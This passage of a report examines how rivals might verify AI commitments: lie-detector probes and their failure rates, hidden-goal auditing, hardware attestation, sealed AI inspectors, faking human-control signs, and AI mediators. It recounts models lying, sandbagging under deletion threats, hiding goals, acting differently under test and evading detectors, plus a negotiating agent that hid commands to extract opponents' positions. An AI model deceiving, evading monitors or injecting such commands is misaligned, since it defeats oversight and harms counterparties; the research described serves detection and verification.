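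The usual method is to ask a model a question neutrally, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, did this in 12 kinds of situation and collected about 200,000 examples. In one example, a chess-playing model was threatened with deletion if it played too well, and it chose a worse move. But when a second AI model reviewed the examples with fuller information, about a quarter of the honesty labels changed. A model may change its answer without lying, for example because it adopts the beliefs of a press officer it is playing, or because it is unsure and the wording of the question changed.

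Other researchers train models to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. The three researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers contradicted. One model translated a user's sentences into French with feminine endings because it believed the user was a woman, then told the user it had no information about their gender.

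Even this method is limited to lies that some known method can expose, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying without some way of discovering what it believes. Birch has most to fear from lies that no known method can expose, and nobody can collect examples of those for testing.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word it reads or writes. Researchers record these numbers during known lies and known honest statements, then fit a formula, called a probe, that scores new statements. The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

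Probes work well on lies like those they were trained on. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.98 on one large model. It caught almost all the lies that researchers had instructed the model to tell, but barely distinguished its unprompted lies from honest answers. Cooney and his co-authors found a similar drop with models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, for which guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. An AI judge that read those models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

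Liars' Bench, a collection that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest set, a model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard probe scored 0.12 on this set for one model, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The set is difficult largely because "I do not know the answer" may be a lie after one question and honest after another. Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a probe by comparing a model's activations when it gave the same denial to questions it could answer and to questions nobody could answer. The probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

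Probes often respond to something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tried eight earlier probes on three sets of trick questions, and each probe failed at least one set. One set asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then offers the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer as a lie. The researchers' own probe passed all three tests, but a rival could devise another that it might fail.

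Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report the best recent result in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models with hidden goals. Each model sometimes denied its own goal and sometimes truthfully denied a goal it didn't have. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others and 0.63 on the last. Simply measuring how inclined each model was to admit the lie worked about as well at the median. The same probes detected falsehoods that several models from Chinese developers told about politically sensitive subjects, scoring at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Those lies resemble the ones a rival state's system might tell, because they come from the developers' ordinary training. But the researchers tested only clearly truthful and clearly deceptive answers, which are easier to tell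 apart.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector is useful only if it rarely accuses an honest system, and under that constraint even one with a high AUROC can miss many cases of dishonesty. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified reports by AI agents. When set to raise false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, the probe missed 43% of the cases, and at 1% it missed 81%.

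The threshold for raising an alarm can also be set wrongly. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and his co-authors repeated the work, they found that the published code didn't set the threshold the way the paper described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73% of lies.

| Source | Lies | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
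|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denials of one model's hidden goal | 94% | 6% | 2% |
| Cooney and colleagues, correcting Apollo | Role-playing | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| *AgentDecept* | Agents' falsified reports | 57% | 43% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept* | Agents' falsified reports | 19% | 81% | 1% |
| Al Zami and colleagues, best of six detectors | Liars' Bench | 47% | 53% | 1% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured false alarms on different kinds of honest answer. If Birch asked 1,000 questions and Alder's system lied in ten of its answers, even the detector in the top row would flag about 20 honest answers along with nine lies. An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate, but would not justify seizing Alder's deposit.

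Detectors that read only the conversation can also do well. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a contest in the summer of 2026, asked teams to detect lies from several models. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the 19 teams, standard detectors performed close to chance on the harder of two sets, while the best entry averaged about 0.97 across both. EleutherAI's own entry relied mostly on a smaller AI judge that checked each answer against its general knowledge. Birch could use such a judge to catch Alder's system giving the wrong capital of Somalia, but the judge would have no information about what the Singapore office bought last Tuesday. EleutherAI also warns that current tests largely neglect deception by omission, so a system could pass them and still mislead Birch by leaving things out.

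### Auditing games and trained confessions

Birch could also try to find out whether Alder's system has a hidden objective. Anthropic researchers tested this kind of search in 2025. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how they gave a model documents about 52 invented biases in the software that grades AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't see its internal activity or training data, did not. Birch would have only the fourth team's level of access unless Alder granted it more.

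Success in such a game may also be weak evidence that a method can detect lies. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the models had been made to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Cooney and his co-authors quote the game's designers as saying that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming), in which case there was no lie to detect.

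Another approach is to train a system to report its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues compared ways of making five groups of dishonest models honest. They used no labelled lies from the models they were testing, just as Birch would have none from Alder's. At first the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Training on examples in which an AI confessed to harmful instructions or earlier lies raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The model with the planted objective improved much less, reaching 36% after the training.

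Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Asking each model whether its own statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which asked the same question of a version of the model trained to be honest, reached 0.88, while probes did worse. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer the question "Did you lie?" and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones. One large model scored at least 0.98 without this training. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

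These methods require the suspect's cooperation. Alder would have to carry out the honesty training, or let Birch do it, and then use the retrained system to answer Birch's questions.

### Honesty when the stakes are high

A system can answer thousands of ordinary questions honestly and still lie about the one that matters. If Birch asked 1,000 test questions and a perfect detector found no lies, Birch could be 95% confident that the system would lie in response to fewer than 0.3% of similar questions. But Alder may need only one lie, and few test questions have a deposit at stake.

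Hollinsworth and colleagues show that a probe that detects lies well in one setting can fail in another. They trained one of their eight models to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny this goal when asked. The model behaved normally with free customers. The probe detected 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers, no better than the probe's false-alarm rate. They suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free customers, which may believe it has no such goal.

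Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder's system will lie about the investments. Birch asks its question, and the probe raises no alarm. If the probe catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, the chance that the answer is a lie falls to about 1.5%. If it catches only 2% of lies, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance is still 20%. Birch can't tell which detection rate applies, because it doesn't know whether the system behaves the same way for an inspector as for Alder's staff.

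A system might also recognise that it is being tested. Cooney and his co-authors cite reports that advanced models have behaved strategically during tests, and note that a model could make its lies easy to catch while researchers assessed a detector, then lie more subtly afterwards. They knew of no study that had looked for this in lie detection, so its effect on the figures above is unknown.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it has noticed a test or intends to lie, which is one reason the judge that read it did so well. Written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have repeatedly and accidentally trained models in ways that influenced their written reasoning, which can teach them to leave out whatever looks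 bad. They also note that models are getting better at working without writing down their reasoning.

Alder has a motive to make its system's lies harder to detect. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Alder controls the training, so it could use a detector that misses more lies and let the model move further from its original behaviour. Birch might respond by keeping its detector secret, but Alder would then have to let an unknown program read its system's internal activity.

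### Whether the tested system is the one that answers

Suppose Alder gives Birch a copy of its system to test, and the copy passes. Alder could still use a different system to answer the real question. This is sometimes called the true-copy problem.

One solution is hardware attestation, in which a processor's manufacturer builds a secret key into it. When the processor loads a model, it computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with the key. Birch checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the copy it tested. Changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint. Birch must trust the manufacturer, and it must also trust that Alder, which has the machine in its own building, has not extracted the key. Trusting the manufacturer might be harder for two states than for two firms, since one state may believe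 that the other controls the manufacturer.

With a cryptographic proof, Birch does not have to trust a chip. Alder first publishes a sealed commitment to its model. It then supplies, with each answer, a mathematical proof that this model produced this answer from this input. Birch can check the proof without seeing the model, much as the physicists' method lets an inspector check a warhead without learning its design. However, producing the proof takes many times more computing than producing the answer, which is a lot for a large model.

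Both methods show which model ran, but neither shows whether it is honest. A dishonest system that passed Birch's tests would produce equally valid signatures and proofs. The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the system's behaviour. All eight hidden-goal models in *Telling FIBS* are the same public model with a small add-on file, so a fingerprint of the main file alone would not distinguish them from the original. A secret instruction in the prompt could also change the system's behaviour without changing that fingerprint.

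A signature from one machine also doesn't show what other machines are doing. Alder could keep a tested, attested and perfectly honest system for Birch to question, while a second system made the investments and the first had no information about them.

### Whether the records are genuine

An honest system will give Birch a wrong answer if it never receives the Singapore records or receives forged ones. Lie detectors would not flag the answer, because the system believes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a probe can be no more accurate than the model's own belief.

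Proof of honesty may therefore encourage Alder to tamper with the records instead of the system. To guard against this, Birch would need records Alder can't alter, such as outside brokers' copies of each order.

### Routes open to rivals

Alder and Birch could train an inspector together, with each side checking all the data and code. If both kept a digital fingerprint of the finished inspector, neither could later substitute another system without the other noticing. But watching the training doesn't guarantee that the inspector will be honest, because nobody yet knows how to train for honesty reliably. Wang and colleagues' best method still left about a third of answers dishonest. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that no practical test would reveal. Each side would therefore have to catch any sabotage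 during training.

They could instead use a model with open weights, which anyone can download. Both could then study its internal activity for as long as they liked, and outside researchers might find flaws that neither had noticed. Most of the experiments described above used open models for this reason. But Alder could practise on its own copy, adjusting its forged records until the model approved them.

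Birch could avoid much of the problem by sending its own AI system to inspect Alder's records. Birch would then need to trust only a system it had built, and attestation could confirm that Alder hadn't replaced it. Alder would have to keep the inspector from passing secrets to Birch, which it could do by controlling what leaves the building. Alder would need to believe the inspector's findings only if Birch accused it of a breach. In that case, a bank holding both deposits would have no more reason to believe Birch's inspector than Birch itself.

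As in Korea, each side could therefore choose an inspector, and the two could compare reports. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each misses 10% of breaches and never raises a false alarm, and that Birch initially puts the chance of a breach at 20%. If one inspector finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If two independent inspectors find nothing, it falls to about 0.25%, because both would miss only 1% of breaches. But if each still misses 10%, and 8% of all breaches are of a kind that neither can recognise because both learned from the same data, together they miss just over 8%. Two clean reports then lower the chance of a breach to about 2%, almost the same as after one.

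Detectors do share weaknesses of this kind. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six types of probe on similar examples, then tested them on the lies about hazardous knowledge. All six rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A seventh probe, trained on other examples of those lies, scored about 0.95. The six probes agreed because none had been trained on such lies, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Two rivals' inspectors could share a similar gap if both started from the same open model or learned from the same public text.

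Rivals could make agreement between two inspectors more informative by choosing inspectors that work differently. One might read approval logs, for example, while the other compared brokers' records with managers' working hours. The rivals could also plant known breaches among the records and count how many both inspectors missed. This would measure how often the inspectors fail together, but only on the kinds of breach the rivals thought to plant.

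## Designs and prototypes for AI inspection of human control

Even if Alder and Birch have chosen an inspector that both believe is honest, they still have to agree on what it will read, what it may report and what happens to the records afterwards. Forethought has sketched a procedure for this, which it calls confidential monitoring and verification.

### The steps of an inspection

Applied to Alder, with invented details, the procedure would work like this:

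1. Alder and Birch jointly hire the inspector and give it a list of questions, such as whether a manager approved every investment above $10 million before Alder placed the order.
2. Alder gives the inspector access to all its data.
3. The inspector looks for gaps and asks for whatever seems to be missing. If the payroll lists eight traders in Singapore but the order log contains no orders from there, it asks for the Singapore orders.
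4. It sends both firms a report that answers the questions and also rates the inspection itself, including how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it.
5. It deletes Alder's data from its servers.

An inspector that never received the Singapore orders can use the rating to report that it found no breach but that Alder withheld an office's records. The firms could agree beforehand to treat poor access as a breach. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where other states can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules.

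The inspector can only ask about gaps it has some reason to suspect. If Alder paid the Singapore traders through another company, the payroll would look complete. Alder could also use AI to generate convincing fake emails, calendars and orders. Forethought therefore suggests starting with a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. More ambitious versions might send robots to visit the offices and interview the staff.

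All this is a design. Forethought calls it technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need to be extremely reliable. Forethought proposes practising on easier problems, such as checking whether documents that a company withholds in a lawsuit are legally privileged. It also doubts that commercial demand alone will pay for development, because many of the benefits would go to people other than the buyers.

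### Sealing the inspector in hardware

Alder needs more than a promise that the inspector will delete its data. In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed running a model under three conditions in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. The model must retain nothing between uses, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. They imagine an extreme version in which engineers build an open model directly into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory.

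One of their examples closely resembles an inspection of Alder. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' passwords safely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and a fixed question. The model reads the company's code and database, but the system lets it answer only "yes" or "no".

The researchers didn't build this system, but they ran a small test of whether a model could judge reliably. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 1,000 colourings of random networks, where a valid colouring used three colours and gave no two connected points the same one. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings, so an inspector with the same record would wrongly accuse about six out of seven compliant parties. Today's models are far more capable. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a correct checking program more often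 than it checked a colouring correctly, which suggests that an inspector should leave counting to ordinary software and use the model for emails and meeting notes.

Such proposals usually use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other software cannot read, combined with hardware attestation. Shumailov and colleagues warned that the equivalent feature on Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips did not keep data in the chip's memory confidential or erase it after use, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

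### Why the inspector should read more than it reports

A cryptographic proof could confirm a particular fact about Alder's records without anyone reading them, but Birch would have to know which fact to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline, but after paying, the buyer receives an elephant, which meets both conditions.

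Alder could mislead Birch in the same way. It might split a $40 million purchase into five orders of $8 million, then prove that a manager approved every investment above $10 million. An inspector that read all the orders could notice the pattern, but it couldn't tell Birch if it were allowed to answer only the agreed questions. The firms could let it propose an extra question, which Alder would have to accept or openly refuse. That would let the inspector be somewhat more candid than honesty alone requires, although the proposed question would itself reveal something about Alder's business.

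*NDAI Agreements* presents an economic model of an inventor who must describe an invention to an investor without having it stolen. AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside sealed hardware, which releases the invention only if they agree on a price and otherwise deletes everything. In the model, the inventor can safely disclose the whole invention if it is worth less than a certain amount. Stephenson and colleagues raise this limit by splitting the invention among machines from different providers, so that several providers would have to collude to steal it.

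Suppose three providers must collude to steal a secret, each has an independent 50% chance of leaving evidence, and each pays $10 million if anyone detects the theft. They escape detection only one time in eight. By the formula, these penalties protect a secret worth up to $210 million, compared with $10 million if a single provider could steal it alone. Fines of this size might protect Alder's trading records, but they would do little to deter a provider whose government wanted to know how a rival's military chooses targets.

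### What researchers have built

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) describes a working prototype that ran small language models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 in secure mode. In one application, a party supplied a confidential document and others asked questions about it. The system was supposed to answer without revealing protected details such as names and places.

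Secure hardware alone didn't protect these details, because the model could repeat them in its answers. When the researchers asked questions designed to extract them, two of the three models revealed protected details every time and the third did so 59% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model to check each answer and a step to rewrite any that revealed protected details. These changes reduced leaks to between 1% and 3% and left the answers almost as accurate as before. But a rival can ask many questions. If each has an independent 3% chance of extracting a secret, 100 questions have a 95% chance of extracting at least one.

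The processor signed fingerprints of the model, the records and the answers, and this added less than 0.2% to the computing time. Searching a database was much slower because the system read every record in the same order for each search. Otherwise, an outsider who saw which records it opened might guess what it was looking for. Duddu and He say this method becomes impractical above 100,000 records. The system can prove that it read every record it received, but not that Alder supplied them all.

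The prototype was tested on public text, not company files. The work also assumes that everyone trusts the chip manufacturers, and it does not cover attacks that infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use.

The inspector also has to obtain the records, and Alder may leave it to its own AI agents to hand them over. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studied how ten language models responded to evidence that a conversation was secure. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions, and another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 to 1. The study simulated the secure hardware and its security checks.

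| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It is supposed to be secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed check, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's disclosure fell by about 71%. Alder's agents might therefore withhold records from a genuine inspector. They might also reveal secrets to an impostor, since an unsupported claim of security had a larger average effect than a passed check. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in confidence, expecting more alliances. The players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances, perhaps because they did not understand that they were protected.

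### Two surveys of treaty verification

Researchers have studied the verification of AI treaties mainly as a problem of monitoring chips. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to check rules on large AI projects. Three use technology:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they do. This could give the most precise evidence, but rivals may distrust the manufacturer.
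- Devices attached to the connections between chips could intercept the data they exchange. Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
- Sensors could measure the chips' power use, which inspectors would compare with the work that the owner had declared. Researchers have yet to solve several technical problems with this method.

The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Governments could use these methods sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how well those people keep it secret.

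In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long some mechanisms would take to develop. They assumed strong political support and rivals with the resources of a state.

| Mechanism | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI developers | Under 1 year |
| An AI system that examines sensitive data and reports only a result | 1–4 years |
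| Keeping a model inside monitored data centres | 1–5 years |
| Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | 2–6 years |
| AI systems that refuse to help break treaties | 1–100 years |

The upper limit in the last row has a question mark in the original, because the task may be as hard as aligning AI in general. In the third row, which comes closest to Forethought's inspector, two countries might jointly build an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models. The estimate, made in November 2024, implies that such systems could be ready between late 2025 and late 2028. Scher and Thiergart note that the systems would also have to be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

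Inspectors could start without most of this technology if governments let them into data centres to count chips and install cameras. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that any of their mechanisms would withstand a superintelligent system trying to evade them.

### Why chips are easier to check than approvals

A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Few companies can make these chips, so governments could track each chip from the factory. Inspectors who know where the chips are can also use a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

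Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days they can provide 21.6 million chip-hours, each equal to one chip working for an hour. If a treaty bans training runs above 5 million chip-hours and inspectors can account for 18 million, the remaining 3.6 million are too few for a banned run, even if the inspectors never learn how they were used.

This method can't check whether a human approved an investment, because Alder's software does the same calculations on the same chips whether a manager studies its recommendation for an hour or nobody reads it. One promising way to prevent large training runs is for inspectors to divide chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the data passing between groups. The chips could still run a finished model such as Alder's, but could not easily train a large one together. A military could accept these restrictions and still let its software choose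 targets.

To check how people use a finished model, inspectors would have to find every running copy and confirm that each had the required supervision. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult in general, and think the most promising solution is to keep the model inside one or a few closely monitored data centres with very good security. But if a model can run on ordinary consumer hardware, they think controlling all such hardware is probably infeasible. Much of the software that approves loans would run on a bank's existing computers.

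A limit on training also has a clear boundary (5 million chip-hours per run), but a promise to keep humans in control concerns what people know and whether they would act on it. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule may fail to achieve its purpose even if inspectors can check it perfectly. This danger is greater for human control, because inspectors have to rely on outward signs of a person's judgement.

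### Signs of human control and how to fake them

Suppose two rival banks agree that a loan officer must review each decision their software recommends. An inspector could look for at least three signs that the officers are in control, but a bank that wanted its officers to approve recommendations without real review could produce all these signs.

| Sign | Possible rule | How a rubber stamp passes |
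|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the software | A named officer can reject any recommendation | The officer loses a bonus for rejecting one, so never does |
| How often they overrule it | Officers reject at least 2% of recommendations | They reject 2% at random |
| How long approval takes | Each case stays open for at least ten minutes | An officer opens 30 cases and goes to lunch |

The rejection rate is hard to interpret even if nobody is trying to cheat. A low rate may mean the officers are inattentive or the software is good. Requiring a minimum rate can also do harm. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are bad. An officer who rejects 200 at random to meet the minimum will stop only about four bad ones, along with about 196 good ones.

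Working hours provide a better check on time. Six officers who each work seven hours a day have 2,520 minutes between them. If the bank decides 5,040 applications a day, they can spend an average of only 30 seconds on each, whatever times the log records. An inspector can calculate this from the payroll and the number of applications. The result can show that the officers didn't have time to review every application carefully. If they did have time, the inspector would still need other evidence that they used it for careful review.

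The inspector could test the officers directly by planting bad recommendations among the real ones, as airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Suppose an attentive officer catches 80% of the planted cases, while an officer who rubber-stamps recommendations rejects only 2% of them, good or bad. If the inspector plants ten and requires the officer to catch at least three, the officer who rubber-stamps has about a 0.1% chance of passing, and the attentive officer has less than a 0.01% chance of failing.

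For this to work, the bank must not know which cases are planted, but its software could recognise a recommendation it didn't make and warn the officer. The bank might also tell its officers to be careful only while the inspector is there, so the tests would have to continue all year. A military would also need a safeguard to prevent a real strike when an officer approved a planted target.

The officers may be the best source. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblowers suit loosely defined commitments, which technical methods often can't check. An officer whose manager has told her to approve everything knows that the review is a sham, but she may need protection before she will say so.

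### How many decisions to sample

An inspector need not read every decision. Suppose that 0.1% of the decisions in a bank's log broke the agreement, and that the inspector recognises a breach whenever it reads one. A decision chosen at random has a 99.9% chance of being compliant. The chance of finding at least one breach among 3,000 is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

Duddu and He's prototype took between 1.9 and 3.2 seconds per record. At that speed, reading the sample would take between about 95 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes, and reading a log of 500,000 decisions would take 11 to 19 days. The prototype's records were short passages, so a full loan file would probably take longer.

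Sampling works less well for rare breaches. If only 0.01% of decisions broke the agreement, a sample of 3,000 would have a 26% chance of including one, and the inspector would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If a military let its software act alone only once in a million decisions, a sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including such a decision, although that one decision might have started a war. Inspectors should therefore read all the most important decisions and sample the rest.

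Sampling the log cannot reveal decisions that the bank never logged. Suppose the bank logs 500,000 properly reviewed loans and makes another 5,000 through a subsidiary without review or logging. About 1% of its loans then break the agreement, but an inspector that read the whole log would find nothing wrong.

The inspector could instead start from a list that the bank doesn't control, such as the payment system's record of transfers to borrowers. It would choose transfers at random and look for a matching approval in the log. A sample of 300 transfers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the unlogged loans. But this wouldn't find people whom the software had refused a loan, because they received no payment. Similarly, an inspector could match each missile that a military fired with an officer's approval, but decisions not to fire would leave nothing to match.

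### How often an accusation is right

An inspector will also make mistakes about the records it reads. Suppose it catches 95% of parties that cheat and wrongly accuses 5% of those that comply. If 10% of parties cheat, its results for 1,000 parties would be:

| | Accused | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cheat | 95 | 5 |
| 900 comply | 45 | 855 |

Of its 140 accusations, 95 (about 68%) are right, and the other 45 are against parties that have done nothing wrong. Its clean reports are much more reliable, because only five of the 860 parties it clears have cheated.

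Two rivals can apply the same arithmetic to each other. If Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder is cheating, an accusation from the inspector should raise Birch's estimate to 68%. The same accusation would raise an estimate of 1% to only 16%, and an estimate of 50% to 95%. An inspector's accusations are therefore least reliable when rivals mostly keep their agreements, which is also when a false accusation would destroy the most trust.

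The firms could require a second inspection before imposing any penalty. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, a second accusation would raise the probability that the accused firm had cheated from 68% to about 98%. Together, the inspections would catch about 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse one compliant firm in 400. To keep its mistakes independent, the second inspection should use different evidence, such as interviews with Alder's managers.

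## Trials of AI as mediator and negotiator

An inspector is useful only after rivals have reached an agreement. Researchers have tested whether AI can help people reach agreements, mostly with volunteers who had little to lose and no secrets to protect.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known trial used the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never spoke to one another. Instead:

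1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election to choose which to show.
4. Participants ranked the statements they saw and privately criticised the winner.
5. The system used their criticisms to write new versions, and they voted again.

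To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each group the mediator, and offered that person a bonus for every statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the researchers didn't test professional mediators.

Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. It didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But views also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may have mattered more than the AI.

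Endorsing a statement is easier than making a concession. Alder and Birch could both endorse a paragraph about the value of human judgement and still stop requiring human approval the next day. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have endorsed a statement because it described their disagreement fairly.

Most later work tries to extend the method. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. If rivals trying to keep humans in charge used such representatives, they would be delegating their discussion of what not to delegate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation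 with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection by Volpe, who argues that training a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in an argument with money at stake. Each of 164 Americans played an online seller, and the language model GPT-4o played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two argued about a refund, the hostile reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Sellers received a fixed payment and could earn a bonus of up to $3, but they got no bonus if either side walked away.

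| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI (two versions of GPT-5) | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could be due to chance. With so few disputes, the results are compatible with the AI mediator reducing failures by 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or increasing them by 11.

The AI mediator suggested a trade-off, such as a partial refund in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened, according to a second language model that scored their emotions. When the two sides had very different priorities, those with an AI mediator tended to reach more valuable deals than those with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

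The design limits what rivals can learn from it, because the mediators never had to persuade anyone to reveal what they wanted. Persuading the parties to do so is the main difficulty in mediating between rivals. Here, sellers had to divide 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered to them, and Hale and Gratch gave the mediators both sides' answers.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students spent about ten minutes with an AI or human mediator preparing for an imaginary conflict with a roommate over chores, guests and noise. The main measures were the students' own ratings of their trust, confidence and readiness, which can't show whether they would have reached a better agreement.

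### Agents that bargain for their owners

Rivals might also use AI to bargain on their behalf. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition between AI negotiating agents. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. Entrants competed for public recognition and free training, so no one lost money if an agent made a bad deal.

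Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. Agents instructed to be dominant got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. The agent that claimed the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then applied pressure whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

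The best all-round agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the share it kept. Its instructions were to work out its goals, limits and strategy before bargaining, and they included safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this plan.

An agent that reveals its owner's lowest acceptable price may be honest, but it negotiates poorly. If Birch could extract Alder's limit with a hidden command, Birch would have no reason to offer more than that. Newer models may resist the commands that worked on GPT-4o-mini, but attackers will also have newer models to search for commands that still work.

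### Why parties may mislead an honest mediator

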